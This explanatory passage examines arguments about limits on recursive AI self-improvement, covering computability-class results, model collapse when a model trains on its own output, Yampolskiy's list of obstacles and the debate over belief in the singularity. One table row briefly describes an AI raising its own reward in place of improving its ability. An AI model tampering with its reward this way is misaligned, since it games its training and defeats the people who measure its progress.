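Lu also proves that an AI can't leave its computability class by rewriting itself. The class contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with the same outside resources could always answer correctly, given unlimited time and memory. The proof uses a single fixed program that simulates the original AI, every revision (including changes to how the AI revises itself) and the final version's answers. This program can decide any problem the final version can. No series of revisions can therefore produce an AI that solves the halting problem.

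Chen and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the paper, write that internal revision can't produce the "qualitative capability jump" that writers on recursive self-improvement casually assume. But leaving the class would be a very unusual jump. An early home computer with unlimited time and memory could decide every problem that today's largest data centre can. The theorem doesn't account for the difference in speed and memory between them, which is most of what people care about in a computer. Good's argument requires a machine that is better at designing machines, and such a machine can belong to the same class as its designer.

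Lu's current version states that the theorem sets no upper limit on practical improvement. In one example, an AI works out answers by a slow method and keeps adding them to a table. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, but its class stays the same.

Outside data doesn't usually change the class either. A programmer could write any finite set of training data into a program, so the data can't make a new kind of problem solvable in this sense. To change class, an AI would need continuing access to something that answers questions no program can answer in general, and physicists know of no such thing. Lu's theorem also covers only exact answers that are always right, so an AI's success rate on research tasks could rise from 20% to 90% without its class changing.

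### Training a model on its own output

A language model that trains its successor on its own text faces a more practical limit. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe it with a standard formula. Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to every possible text, and R those of its successor. With unlimited samples from Q, the successor's training loss is

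H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) depends only on the current model and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from it. D is zero if R equals Q and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to an exact copy, and training of this kind has no reason to produce anything better.

With limited samples, a successor drifts from its parent by chance, and rare texts tend to disappear. In a simple model, each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last. Diversity, the chance that two random samples differ, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 5% of the original diversity is left after 300 generations.

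Outside data can correct the drift. Chen and colleagues report an earlier version of this work as requiring a stream of outside signal that never dwindles to nothing. Zenil and colleagues now consider that too strong. Suppose outside data makes up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter, and so on. The share shrinks towards zero, but 99 updates remove 99% of the original error. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too quickly, and half the error remains forever. (Both calculations assume unlimited samples.)

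Zenil and colleagues count human writing as an outside signal, along with the rules of a game, a proof checker, a measured running time or a failed experiment. AlphaZero's self-play and the agents that wrote proofs in Lean were therefore not closed loops, even though AI produced nearly all the material.

They tested the difference on 48 hidden rules for generating sequences of bits. The learner saw eight bits and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it used its own predictions as new evidence, it predicted later bits correctly 53.8% of the time, little better than chance. When it received true bits from random positions, it reached 99%, and when it could choose the positions, it reached 100%. In all three cases its favoured rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so this consistency was not a sign of progress. The learner was almost certain to do poorly when it relied on its own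 predictions, because the first eight bits didn't identify the rule.

More computation on the same data can also help. In a second experiment, the learner saw only 16 bits. Methods that searched through possible rules predicted better when they could consider longer rules, and the best reached 74.8%. A small neural network trained only to predict the next bit reached 54.4%. Information theory limits what a learner can extract from its data, but a learner with limited time may be far below that limit.

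Zenil and colleagues conclude that self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit models such as programs or equations. A neural network may do this itself, and they write that Fable and Astra already include such methods. Their result therefore limits pure self-imitation, which is not how those systems improve. Zenil and colleagues see a harder problem in open-ended research, where an AI may have to improve its own tests as well as its answers, with no fixed rule, like checkmate in chess, for judging whether the new tests are better.

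### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy lists many more obstacles, including Rice's theorem, the Löbian obstacle and the build-up of unnoticed errors. The table gives some that raise different problems.

| Obstacle | Why it might stop self-improvement | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Matter, energy and the speed of light limit computing | A real ceiling, but probably a very distant one |
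| Finished problems | Nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers | Only problems that already have a perfect solution |
| "No free lunch" theorems | Averaged over all possible problems, every search method does equally well | Little, because real problems have patterns that some methods exploit better |
| Trade-offs | A change may improve chess and harm poker | Makes progress harder to define, but some changes help with both |
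| Self-understanding | A system may be too complex to understand itself | Less than it seems, because researchers already improve networks they only partly understand |
| Self-simulation | A full model of itself would fill all its memory | An AI can test a successor on another machine |
| Procrastination | Making a change tomorrow may always look as good as making it today | Disappears if delay has a cost |
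| Tampering with rewards | An AI may raise its own reward instead of its ability | A serious risk, but one of motive and not of capability |

Yampolskiy also compares a machine that produces more intelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fails because no known law conserves intelligence, and an AI draws on outside electricity and data. Yampolskiy still thinks that present systems are probably so far below the physical limits that a system near those limits would seem superintelligent to people.

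### Whether belief in the singularity needs a proof

The failure of these arguments doesn't prove that self-improvement will go far. Yampolskiy summarises a positive argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that if each AI can build one slightly more capable than itself, enough generations will produce a superintelligent one. This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI. Otherwise, the gains could shrink. If each were half the size of the last, even infinitely many would add up to only twice the first.

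Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, object to believing in the singularity at all on such grounds. They consider claims that are both momentous and about something nobody has seen, such as the claim that the singularity will arrive within a century. They recognise three positions on when a person may believe such a claim:

- **Rationalism** requires a deductive proof or argument.
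- **Empiricism** requires direct perception of the thing itself.
- **Fideism** permits belief without evidence, or even against it.

They argue that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has perceived it. They conclude that believers are fideists, whose reliance on faith may be acceptable in religion but isn't in science.

This is a good objection to certainty, but the three positions leave out most of the reasoning that people use about the future. A weather forecaster can't prove that it will rain tomorrow or see tomorrow's rain, but can have good grounds for saying that it probably will. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research can similarly justify assigning some probability to the singularity, even if they are too imprecise to justify a high one. Even if belief in the singularity were unjustified, machines might still be able to build better machines.

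Bringsjord and Bringsjord also claimed that direct observation counted against the singularity, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in natural language. That was a reasonable description of computers in 2011. Computers can now hold long conversations, so the same test no longer counts against the singularity, although conversation alone is weak evidence for it.
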